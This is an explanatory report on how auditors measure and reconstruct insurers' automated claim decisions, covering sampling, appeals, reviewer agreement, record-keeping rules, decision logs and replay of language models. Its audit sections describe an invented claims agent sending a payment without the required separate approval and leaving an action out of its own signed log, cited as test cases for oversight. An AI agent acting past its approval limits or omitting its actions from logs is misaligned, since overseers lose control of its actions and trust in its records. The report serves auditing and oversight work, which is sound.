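| Type of denial | Files read | Share that met the rules | 95% confidence interval | Estimated number in that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 247 | 13.3% | 8.9% to 19.3% | 1,631 |
| Payment | 183 | 18.1% | 11.7% to 26.8% | 28,949 |

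For payments, "the rules" were Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules, so the 18 percent are errors. The 13 percent is harder to interpret because many of those requests met Medicare's coverage rules but failed a stricter requirement the insurer had added, such as having an X-ray before a CT scan. Medicare's guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to tell whether insurers could add such requirements. It could say only that original Medicare would probably have approved the care.

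AHIP, the insurers' trade association, responded that they had approved 95 percent of prior authorization requests in 2018, as ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported. This doesn't contradict the review. If insurers deny 5 percent of requests and 13 percent of those denials are wrong, wrong denials are about 0.7 percent of all requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, noted that the insurers denied payment about as often as original Medicare did, according to a legal commentary that Pandya co-wrote. But insurers that deny the same share of bills can make very different numbers of mistakes.

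AHIP also called the sample "extraordinarily small". The confidence interval already allows for the sample's size, and even the lower end would mean about 1,100 such denials in one week. The short period is a more serious limit, because HHS OIG multiplied the weekly figures by 52 to suggest about 85,000 such authorization denials and 1.5 million such payment denials a year. That assumes the first week of June was typical. The data are also from 2019, before insurers had today's language models, so they can't show how often current software is wrong.

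Most wrong payment denials in the sample came from human mistakes, such as overlooking a document in the file, or from badly programmed or outdated systems. The sample contained too few wrong denials to estimate how common each cause was across the insurers. A sample large enough to measure an error rate may therefore be too small to show how much each cause contributes to it.

### New samples after each change

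Claims decided by different versions of the software belong in different strata. Suppose the invented insurer installs a new version on 1 December that gets 10 percent of claims wrong, which adds up to about 400 errors by the end of the year. A sample of 109 claims from the whole year would have a 40 percent chance of including none of those errors. A sample of 42 claims from December would have only about a 1 percent chance of missing them all.

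The insurer's quality reviewers can draw a few files every day from the first claims that a new version decides, and compare their error rate with the old version's, without waiting until the end of the year. If they run a weekly test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they can expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing is wrong, so a bad week is a reason to read more files before anyone withdraws the software.

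A sudden rise in denials is another reason to take a sample. According to a Senate subcommittee report published on GovInfo, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose significantly as the company began automating its reviews. A company committee approved one automated model after learning that it produced faster reviews and more denials. The rise doesn't show whether the extra denials were wrong. To find out, an auditor would compare samples from before and after the change.

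"Each change" has to include changes to policy wording, thresholds, data sources and vendors' products as well as new software, and the auditor needs the dates of all of them. The endorsement fault arose because the invented insurer changed its policy wording without updating the coverage rules, so a list of software releases would show nothing on that date.

CMS found similar problems when it audited Medicare insurers in 2025, although it carried out fewer audits than usual because of a dispute over a contract award. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* attributes some of the faults to system changes that insurers had not fully tested. At one insurer, weekend processing of eligibility files temporarily ended coverage that should have stayed active. Elsewhere, part of a prior authorization system failed after an update, and the system then mishandled appeals.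 CMS advises insurers to test changes before and after introducing them, and to watch rejected claims for unusual trends.

### From one wrong decision to every affected claim

When an auditor understands why the software made an error, sampling is no longer the best tool. The insurer can search all its claims for the same conditions. For the endorsement fault, the search would go like this:

1. The auditor describes the fault precisely: the policy included the newer endorsement on the date of loss, the cause was a backed-up drain, and the coverage check failed.
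2. The insurer searches every claim since the newer endorsement took effect, including claims from before the audit year.
3. The auditor reads a sample of the matches. Some denials may be correct for another reason, such as a lapsed policy.
4. The auditor also reads a sample of similar claims that did not match. If the language model recorded a backed-up drain as "flood" or "plumbing", the search would miss it.
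5. The insurer reopens the affected claims and pays what it owes.

One insurer in the 2022 review had denied a $108 bill because of a programming mistake. Its system should have sent certain bills to an employee to choose the provider's correct tax number. Instead, the system chose the wrong number itself, which made a physical therapy provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. After the investigators asked for the file, the insurer found the mistake, paid the bill and told HHS OIG that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

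CMS builds such searches into its regular audits of Medicare insurers. The insurer sends CMS lists, called universes, of all its decisions from a recent period. The 2023 text of CMS's *Part C Organization Determinations, Appeals, and Grievances (ODAG) Program Audit Protocol* sets the period at two weeks for insurers with at least 500,000 members and up to twelve weeks for smaller ones. Auditors check ten cases from each list against the insurer's systems. Then they test every decision on the lists for lateness, since this requires only dates and times.

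To check whether denials were right, the auditors choose 30 denied requests from different kinds of care. They read each file for clinical accuracy and check that the insurer sent a proper notice and used a qualified reviewer. About an hour before the review session, the insurer learns which cases they chose. CMS's *Routine Program Audit Process Overview* (2025) calls these samples "targeted", meaning that the auditors pick the cases on purpose, and CMS doesn't calculate an error rate from them.

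CMS measures how many people each fault affected. The insurer has two business days to explain the cause and then ten to list everyone affected, which CMS calls an impact analysis. If the insurer can't produce the list, CMS reports that the fault affected an unknown number of people. The analysis goes back only to the start of the period that the universes cover. For the largest insurers, that period starts two weeks before the audit letter, so the list can leave out people whom an older fault harmed.

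These searches support one argument for automation, that software errors are easier to trace than human ones. The insurer with the tax number problem could look for other bills that met the same conditions, but no database query can find every file in which a tired employee overlooked a document. Software errors can also be easier to correct. In 2025, CMS began to confirm some simple corrections, such as changes to system settings, by looking at the system or its documents. Before that, insurers needed a full follow-up audit for every correction.

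The argument is convincing for fixed rules, but only after someone has found the first error. Until then, each repetition adds another wrong decision. The argument is also less convincing when software and people cause an error together. A search of the invented insurer's database would list all 4,150 denials that followed a flag, but an auditor would have to read the files to find the 1,900 wrong ones.

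### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

Appeals might be an easier way to measure wrong denials, since someone has already reviewed those cases. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analysed figures for 2025 from the largest insurers. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of the standard prior authorization denials that patients or their doctors appealed, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 percent in plans that people buy through the federal insurance marketplace. For 2024, KFF had found that 80.7 percent of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded, but that analysis covered a wider group of insurers, so the lower figure for 2025 doesn't show a decline.

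None of these figures is an error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose that 10 percent of the invented insurer's wrongly denied customers appeal, along with 2 percent of its correctly denied customers. That makes 190 appeals from the first group and 45 from the second. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, 81 percent succeed, although only 46 percent of its denials were wrong. If the insurer then halved its wrongful denials, they would make up 30 percent of all denials, but 68 percent of appeals would still succeed.

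People often appeal only a very small share of denials. In 2024, people with marketplace plans appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied in-network claims, according to KFF figures in Likelier's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Insurers reversed 34 percent of the appealed denials, or about one in every thousand denials overall, so an auditor can learn almost nothing about the rest from appeals.

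An auditor can still use appeals to work out how high or low the error rate could be. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and insurers reversed 95 percent of those, or about 17 percent of all denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every other appealed denial was right, between 17 and 99 percent of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

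Even the 17 percent depends on the assumption that the outcome of a review shows whether the original denial was correct. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a document that was missing from the first request. In that case, the original decision could have been correct on the evidence then in the file. An insurer that reviews its own denial may also wrongly uphold it.

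The success rate of appeals also depends on the appeal process. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. HHS OIG has suggested that this gives those insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal, which may be why they reverse more denials than other insurers. For inpatient rehabilitation, the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed ranged from 14 to 86 percent, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. An insurer at 14 percent may make better first decisions, or it may be worse at acknowledging its mistakes.

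LeadingAge, an association that had asked for the investigation, concludes in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that the insurers' initial decisions were often wrong. The nursing facility appeals reasonably support this, but the figures can't show how many of the other denials were wrong. Only a random sample of denials can show that. In the 2022 review, an estimated 1,631 denied authorization requests met Medicare's rules, and insurers had reversed only 343 of those denials within three months. An auditor who looked only at reversals would have missed almost four in five of these denials.

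High reversal rates still help auditors decide where to look. In the nursing facility data, the contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials that patients appealed. The insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else. NaviHealth's cases and those of nursing home residents would make sensible strata for a file review.

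### When expert reviewers disagree

All these error rates depend on someone's judgement that a decision was wrong, and two experts may judge the same file differently. To measure this, the auditor gives some files to two reviewers, who work separately and don't see each other's answers. Suppose they read 100 of the invented insurer's denials:

| | Second reviewer: denial wrong | Second reviewer: denial right | Total |
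|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: denial wrong | 38 | 10 | 48 |
| First reviewer: denial right | 8 | 44 | 52 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 82 files. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, even if both gave their answers at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of files on which they agree, 0.82, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, 0.48 × 0.46 + 0.52 × 0.54, or about 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

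The reviewers found almost the same error rates, 48 and 46 percent, even though they disagreed about 18 files. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two reviewers agree on individual files. It would be more honest to report that between 38 and 56 percent of the denials are wrong, depending on the disputed files, which a third reviewer can then decide.

The correction for chance matters most when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 automatic payments and each marks two different payments as wrong. They agree on 98 percent of the files, but kappa is about zero because they have no errors in common.

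Reviewers' mistakes also distort low error rates more than high ones. If a reviewer wrongly marks 2 percent of correct decisions as errors, the measured error rate for denials rises only from 46 to 47 percent. For automatic payments it rises from 0.6 to 2.5 percent, and most of the measured errors are then the reviewer's mistakes. A second reviewer should therefore check every file that the first marks as wrong, and a random selection of those marked as right to find errors the first reviewer missed.

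In the 2022 federal review, three physicians discussed a case if the first physician thought the care was medically necessary or wanted other opinions. If the first physician thought it was unnecessary and did not ask for a discussion, the denial counted as correct. This probably lowered the 13 percent estimate. A specialist in coverage rules independently read some files a second time, but HHS OIG did not publish how often the reviewers agreed.

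Some disagreements come from the rules. Two physicians may agree that a patient needs a CT scan but disagree about whether the insurer may require an X-ray first. More medical opinions won't settle this, so the auditor should count such cases separately and ask the regulator what the rule means.

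## What records does it take to reconstruct one decision?

Every error rate so far depends on an auditor reading a claim file and judging whether the insurer was right. To do that, the auditor has to reconstruct the decision, which means establishing from records what the insurer knew at the time, which policy wording applied, what the software produced and what people did next. US regulators have long required insurers to keep files that make this possible, but their rules predate today's software and do not list the records it should produce. For the flooded basement claim, the denial letter does not identify either of the two editions of the endorsement that the auditor has to compare.

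### The old rule on claim files

NAIC's *Unfair Property/Casualty Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997), the template for state rules on home and car claims, requires insurers to keep detailed documentation in each claim file "in order to permit reconstruction of the insurer's activities relative to ...". This includes communications, transactions, notes, work papers, claim forms and bills. Each relevant document must have the date the insurer received, processed or mailed it. The insurer must also be able to produce basic data, such as the dates of loss and of payment or denial, for every claim from the current year and the two years before. A companion template, NAIC's *Unfair Life, Accident and Health Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997), has its own section on claim files.

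*File and Record Documentation*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations that took effect in 1993, requires claim files to be detailed enough that "pertinent events and the dates of the events can be reconstructed" and an examiner can determine what the insurer did. Insurers must keep the files for the current year and the four years before it, so a file from March 2026 must be kept until the end of 2030. Under NAIC's template, the basic data on the same claim must stay available until the end of 2028.

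California excuses gaps in an insurer's records if a catastrophe or other unusual circumstances caused them. The insurer has to prove those circumstances to the regulator and submit a plan for keeping records in the meantime. An insurer that never stored its software versions would struggle to use this exception.

Neither text mentions models or software versions, and NAIC's still requires insurers without paper files to make them viewable on a cathode ray tube. But the duty is broad. If software checks whether a policy covers a loss, that check is one of the insurer's activities, and nobody can reconstruct it from a denial letter alone. An insurer could reasonably argue that the rule doesn't extend to the arithmetic inside a model, but the argument is weak when applied to which edition of a policy the program used.

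For life insurance claims, the Utah Administrative Code's *File and Record Documentation* requires insurers to keep a duplicate of the policy as issued. If the basement claim file had included a similar copy and the policy's later endorsements, the auditor would have had the right wording immediately.

### Does the EU's logging duty cover claims?

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that Annex III lists as high-risk. The EU postponed it in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of them, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

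Most claims software will probably be exempt from the duty. Annex III covers AI that assesses individual customers' risk or sets their premiums in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude from this category software that checks whether a health claim is valid or calculates the payout, as well as all software for home and motor insurance. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

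A system that an insurer uses both to price health policies and to handle claims would still be high-risk under the draft, because pricing need not be its only purpose. A system that a public authority uses to grant or refuse healthcare or sickness benefits falls under a separate entry in the list. But if a high-risk system was on the market before December 2027 and is not intended for public authorities, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

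The Act's retention period for logs is also short compared with those for claim files. Companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP. If a customer appealed or sued after that, the insurer might still have the claim file but not the software's logs.

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) sets out how supervisors should interpret European insurance law that applies to claims software. Under the Opinion, insurers should keep records of training data, testing data and modelling methods, in proportion to the risk. EIOPA's sample list for higher-risk uses includes the reasons for using AI, the staff responsible, the code and the expected performance. These records describe how the insurer built and manages a model, but an auditor could not use them to find out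 which endorsement the software used for a particular customer. EIOPA also expects insurers to explain on request how AI influenced a decision that materially affects a customer, which is hard to do without a record of that decision.

### What a decision record contains

A decision record is the part of the claim file and system logs that shows what the insurer decided, which inputs and software version it used, and who handled the decision. Its parts come from many systems, so the auditor needs to know which system or person wrote each one.

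| Record | Contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Notice of loss, photographs and invoices, with dates of receipt | The insurer's app and mail systems |
| Policy | Full wording and endorsements in force on the date of loss | The policy administration system |
| Model and prompt | Version and settings of each model, and the instructions given to a language model | The platform that runs the model, often a vendor's |
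| Retrieved documents | The exact text or table that the software looked up, with its edition | The retrieval software |
| Scores and thresholds | Fraud and routing scores, and the thresholds that applied that day | The scoring and routing software |
| Rules | Version, inputs and result of each rule that ran | The rules engine |
| Tool calls | Each request that an agent sent to another program, with its details and the reply | The agent and the other program, separately |
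| Human actions | Who opened the file, what the screen displayed, what they changed or decided, and when | The claims system, and reviewers in their notes |
| Letter | Final text and date of sending | The letter software and the mailing company |
| Payment | Payee, amount and date | The payment software and the bank |

Many systems keep only the latest value of each field. If the customer corrects the date of loss after the denial, and the new date overwrites the old one, an auditor can no longer see the date the software used. The insurer has to keep both dates. It also needs a common reference, such as the claim number plus a number for each decision, to connect entries in different systems.

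*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a record format for AI agents that similarly records what the agent asserted, against which source, who asserted it, when and how. Each record includes a hash of the source, a short fingerprint computed from a document that changes if the document does. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a policy document is the one the software read. But nobody can recover the document from its hash, so the insurer must also keep the policy.

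### Rebuilding the basement claim

Suppose the drain backed up on 9 March 2026 and the customer sent her plumber's invoice, for $8,400, on 11 March. The auditor starts from the denial and works back:

1. **The letter.** The insurer mailed it on 12 March. The reason it gives is that the customer's water backup endorsement covers a failed sump pump but not a backed-up drain. It names the clause, as NAIC's template requires, but not the edition. It is also well within the template's limit of 21 days from proof of loss.
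2. **The reviewer's actions.** The claims system recorded that a reviewer opened the file at 9:20, viewed the summary and the failed coverage check, and denied the claim at 9:26. The reviewer added no reasons, so the reason in the letter came from the coverage check.
3. **The routing.** The model gave the claim a score of 0.81, above the threshold of 0.50. This explains why a person received the claim, but not why the insurer denied it.
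4. **The rule.** The rules engine compared the cause, "backed-up drain", with the list of causes that the endorsement covers. It found no match. According to the log, the list came from the endorsement's 2021 edition.
5. **The input.** The auditor reads the plumber's invoice, which also gives a backed-up drain as the cause. The language model had extracted it correctly.
6. **The policy.** The policy administration system has the 2025 edition in force on 9 March, since the customer's renewal the previous October. That edition covers backed-up drains. The denial was wrong.
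7. **The change history.** The insurer introduced the 2025 edition on 1 July 2025, but nobody updated the list in the coverage rules. The auditor now knows the cause and the date from which to search for other affected claims.

Until the sixth step, all the records agree. The invoice matches the extracted cause, the rule gives the correct answer for the edition it used, and the letter states the reason that the rule produced. An auditor who stopped there would mark the denial correct. The error appears only when the auditor retrieves the policy from a different system that the coverage software does not write to.

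### Removing one record at a time

Taking away a single record weakens the reconstruction in a different way each time:

| Missing record | What the auditor can no longer establish | What the auditor can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and photographs | Whether a drain really backed up, and so whether the denial was wrong | The rule used the wrong edition |
| Policy in force on 9 March | That the denial was wrong | The decision matched the edition that the software used |
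| Edition that the rule used | Why the denial was wrong | The policy covered the loss |
| Cause that the language model extracted | That the right edition would have led to payment | The rule used the wrong edition |
| Routing score and threshold | Why a person received the claim | The whole endorsement error |
| Reviewer's actions | Whether the reviewer saw the right edition and ignored it | The denial was wrong, and the rule used the wrong edition |
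| Letter | What reason the customer received, and whether it named the clause | The denial was wrong |
| Change history | How long the fault lasted | The error in this one claim |
| Bank record | That the insurer did not pay the claim later | The original denial was wrong |

The auditor needs the extracted cause in the fourth row to know that updating the endorsement would have been enough. If the language model had misread the invoice and recorded the cause as "flood", the claim might have failed under both editions.

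A missing policy is the most dangerous gap because the auditor may not notice it. If the auditor has only the 2021 edition, the denial looks correct. With most other gaps, the auditor at least knows that a question remains open.

Overwriting can also lead an auditor to blame the wrong person. Suppose the insurer updated the list in May, after a complaint, without keeping the old one. An auditor who arrived in June would find a correct list, a wrongful denial and the name of the reviewer who issued it, and would probably conclude that the reviewer had made a mistake. Running the old claim through the current software wouldn't reveal the error, because the software would use the updated list and approve the claim.

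### Contradicted, supported or undecidable

An auditor needs a consistent way to report what the surviving records prove. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts one from professional auditing. The "claims" in that title are statements that a company makes about its software, not requests for insurance money. A statement is auditable if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence:

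- the policy that the software must follow, including its version
- the actions and the period that the statement covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The statement "Our software checks claims properly" fails on all four counts. The insurer could instead state that every coverage check on a home claim closed in 2026 used the endorsement edition in force on the date of loss, as version 4 of its claims manual requires. The records needed to check this would be the rules engine's log and the policy administration system's history.

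The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a statement. It is *contradicted* if the records establish even one violation. It is *supported* if they cover every action in the period and all of them comply. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record. The basement claim is enough to contradict the insurer's statement about its coverage checks. To support that statement, the auditor would need reliable records of every check that year.

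Zhao doesn't discuss sampling, but the verdicts work well with acceptance sampling. If an auditor reads 109 randomly chosen files, a single bad one can contradict a statement about every claim. If all 109 are good, they can support only the weaker statement that fewer than 7 percent of claims contain the error.

Undecidable files also affect the sample's result. Suppose the auditor reviews 109 files and finds two errors, plus three files with too few records to judge. The auditor can stop if there are only two errors, but needs a second sample if the three undecidable files bring the total to five. The auditor should report both possibilities, because dropping the three files would reward the insurer for poor records, and counting them as wrongful denials would treat missing records as proof.

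Zhao advises auditors to report a lost record separately from the verdict. This suits insurance because if a decision can't be reconstructed from the claim file, the insurer may have broken the record-keeping rule even if it was right to deny the claim.

### Checking payments against the bank

Zhao's main example is an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm says that a person approves every external email. To test this, an auditor compares the agent's log with two records the agent does not write: the approvals on a separate server and the deliveries at the mail gateway that every email must pass through.

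Claim payments allow a similar test, with the bank in place of the mail gateway. Suppose the invented insurer lets an agent issue payments. It states that in March a person approved the payee and amount of every payment above $5,000 before the agent sent it. The auditor has the agent's log, the log of a separate approval system and the bank's record of payments. The evidence could lead to these findings:

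| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, with the approval step switched on | Undecidable for March, because settings don't show what happened |
| A $6,200 payment, for which all three records have the same payee and amount, and the approval came first | This payment complied |
| A $9,000 payment at the bank, a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window, and no approval in a complete approval log | Violation, so the statement about March is contradicted |
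| A $7,500 payment from an hour for which the approval log is lost | Undecidable for this payment |
| Four payments at the bank but only three in the agent's signed log, and no approval for the fourth | Undecidable for the fourth payment until another record shows who sent it |

The $9,000 payment is a violation because the insurer's policy requires approval in the separate system. The click shows only that someone using a certain account pressed a button in a program the agent's operator controls. Even a proper approval wouldn't show whether the approver had understood the claim.

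The auditor has to trace the agent's entries to the bank's records to check that the recorded payments took place, and trace the bank's entries back to check that the agent recorded every payment. For this, the agent's log must include the payee and the amount. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for AI agents requires a log of the action requested, but not of details such as the recipient. An entry that reads only "payment issued" is very hard to match with a line on a bank statement. The auditor will also have to explain some ordinary differences, since one transfer may settle several claims and a cheque may never reach the bank.

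Bank records don't show denials, because a denial moves no money. The basement claim would leave no trace at the bank, and neither would a claim that the software lost. For denials, the auditor needs other independent records, such as a count of incoming notices from a system that the claims software can't edit, and the mailing company's record of letters. The invented insurer in the previous section paid 45,850 of its 50,000 closed claims, so the mailing company should have a record of 4,150 denial letters. If it had only 4,100, 50 customers may never have received a decision.

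### Why a signed log can be incomplete

Software vendors sometimes offer signed, tamper-evident logs as audit trails. A digital signature shows who produced an entry. In a *hash chain*, each entry also includes the hash of the one before, so if someone later edits the second entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the third. The company that writes the log could recompute the whole chain after an edit, so an outside party should periodically save a copy of the latest hash.

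These methods protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but they do not guarantee that the log is complete. If the agent never records a payment, the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

Zhao gives a short proof of this using two possible versions of March. In the first, the agent sends two payments, both approved. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The signed log is identical in both cases, however strong the signatures, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

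Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over the log detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The experiment is small, but its result for omissions is consistent with the proof.

The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that the people under audit don't control it. A bank's records usually meet that condition. A second log that the same vendor runs on another computer may not. Zhao's method is also untested, since the email case is a teaching example and nobody ran an agent for it. An insurer buying claims software can still apply the main lesson by asking the vendor which records its product doesn't write.

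### A test of fuller decision records

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) provides some evidence that fuller records help auditors. It proposes software that chooses between possible actions under a set of rules and saves a "decision artifact" for each choice. In the full design, the artifact contains the request, the versions of the rules, the circumstances, the options considered, the one selected, the ones rejected and the reasons.

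Chernov tested a prototype on published rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. In each of ten decisions, the prototype had to choose between an option that complied with a rule and one that didn't. Chernov then compared its artifacts with the ordinary log of a checker that receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it:

| Auditor's question | Ordinary log | Decision artifact |
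|---|---|---|
| Did the system accept the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | No | Yes |
| What else did it consider? | No | Yes |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an option available that complied? | No | Yes |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again from the record? | No | Yes |

The artifact answered all six questions and the log answered two. Chernov could also derive all ten decisions again from their artifacts alone.

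The comparison's design favours the artifact, because Chernov both wrote the questions and built the prototype, and a checker that sees only one proposal can't record the alternatives. Ten decisions about computer programs are also weak evidence about insurance. Even the prototype's records left out the circumstances of each decision and included rule versions only in error messages.

Deriving a decision again is also a limited check. It compares the option the software chose with the highest-ranked option that, according to the artifact, passed the rules, but it does not check whether the rules were the right ones. If an artifact for the basement claim contained a failed coverage check, an auditor could derive the denial from it every time, even if the check applied the wrong rule. Kadaboina's format has the same limit. A program could confirm that the clause in the denial letter appears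 in its recorded source, the 2021 edition, without detecting that this edition was out of date. Kadaboina acknowledges that such a record documents how someone reached a decision, not whether it was right.

In a first run, Chernov's prototype disagreed with the published answers in five of 42 cases, all involving exemptions, which the software's rule format could not express properly. After Chernov corrected the format, the prototype agreed in all 42. Insurance endorsements are similar exceptions, so an auditor has good reason to look closely at how the software recorded and applied them.

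### Privacy, storage and legal risk

Fuller records also contain more about customers. A claim file can include medical details, photographs of someone's bedroom and bank account numbers, and every extra copy could leak. Zhao recommends that the independent record hold only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can see it and how long it is kept. An auditor checking payments against the bank's records needs the claim number, payee, amount and time, but not the diagnosis. Other logs can point to the single protected copy of a document and store its hash, so the auditor can confirm the document hasn't changed.

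Storage is a weaker objection. At one megabyte per decision record, the invented insurer would need 50 gigabytes for a year's claims and 250 for five years' claims, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Photographs take far more space, but the claim file has to contain them anyway. The insurer can store each policy edition and each set of instructions for the language model once and refer to it by number.

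Connecting old systems that were never designed to share records costs more, as does getting information from vendors. EIOPA suggests contract terms and external audits where a vendor's intellectual property limits access. Its sample list also lets an insurer use other measures if storing a high-impact model's training data and settings would be too burdensome, as long as the model can still be audited. That flexibility makes sense for training data, but less so for the inputs and policy edition behind a single denial, which take up little space and may be impossible to recover later.

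Insurers may worry most about legal exposure. The log entry that names the 2021 edition is evidence a customer's lawyer would want, and the same entry appears in the records of 249 other denials. NAIC's template does not itself give customers a right to sue, but they may sue over the policy, and regulators can examine the files. An insurer with less detailed records would leave less evidence of this fault.

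Without the policy and the original documents, the insurer also couldn't prove that its correct denials were correct. And if its logs didn't name the edition that each check used, it would have no quick way to find the affected customers after the first complaint. It might have to reread all 4,150 denials instead of searching for 250.

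## Can re-running the model or reading its explanation replace the record?

An auditor with incomplete records cannot replace them by running the software again or reading its explanation of the decision. Running the software again on the stored inputs of a past decision, called a *replay*, requires most of the records it would be replacing, and a language model may answer the same request differently each time. An explanation can leave out the factor that drove the decision. Auditors can still use replays and explanations to decide what to check in the claim file.

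### What the insurer must freeze

| Software | What the insurer must keep | What to expect from a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The rules, the lists they consult, the inputs and the date of the decision | Exactly the same result |
| Stored predictive model | The model file, the code that prepares its inputs, the input values on that day, the supporting software and the threshold | The same score, apart from tiny rounding differences |
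| Language model reached through a vendor | The full request, including instructions and retrieved documents, and the model's exact version and settings. The vendor controls the model itself and the computers that run it. | Often a different text, and sometimes a different answer |

Fixed rules are the easiest to replay. The insurer must keep the original date, because a rule that checks whether a policy is in force might otherwise use today's date. If the replayed result differs from the logged one, something has changed or is missing, so the mismatch is itself a finding.

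With predictive models, the inputs are often harder to recover than the model file. If the routing model uses the number of claims a customer made in the past three years, the auditor needs that number as it stood on the day the model scored the claim. With the right inputs, the model should again give the basement claim a score of 0.81.

Vendor-hosted models can be less stable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five hosted models that return a choice with a probability, and sent each the same 50 questions twice. Four models repeated every choice and the fifth repeated 96 percent. The probabilities moved by 0.007 to 0.039 on average, and by 0.111 at most. At the invented insurer, a shift of 0.111 could lift a score of 0.45 above the threshold of 0.50, and the claim would go to a reviewer instead of being paid automatically.

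Agents are harder to replay because they use other programs, whose data may have changed. The auditor can supply those programs' stored replies, but needs a plan for requests that have no stored reply. The auditor must also disconnect the payment software, or the replay could pay the claim twice.

Two runs of an agent can reach the same decision in different ways. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs of models on two invented financial tasks. In one task, an agent repeated its decision in all three trials on 84 percent of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent of cases. In one of these cases, it quarantined a faulty trade record all three times but called the tool for escalating to a person only once. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed the difference.

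### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software usually samples, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. A fixed seed, the starting number for the random choices, can make sampling repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it does not remove differences in the calculations themselves.

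Those differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes differences between re-runs of a model to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. The answer to an insurer's request can therefore depend on how busy the vendor's server was at that moment, which the insurer cannot record. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this explanation. The lab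 disputes it because the same calculation on the same processor gave identical results 1,000 times.

Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, this fix raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

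Hardware can also change the result of a re-run. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On one set of mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. The variation disappeared when the calculations used more digits of precision. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these numerical effects hardly change token probabilities near 0 or 1, but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An auditor should therefore expect more variation in borderline claims than in clear ones.

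### How often the answer itself changes

Re-running the model can change its decision, which matters more than a change in wording. Suzuki (2026) tested a task much like a coverage check in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*. Seven commercial models, each accessed through two routes, had to judge whether documents met a requirement, give a reason and quote the evidence. Suzuki sent each of these 14 services 70 requests, five times a day on two days.

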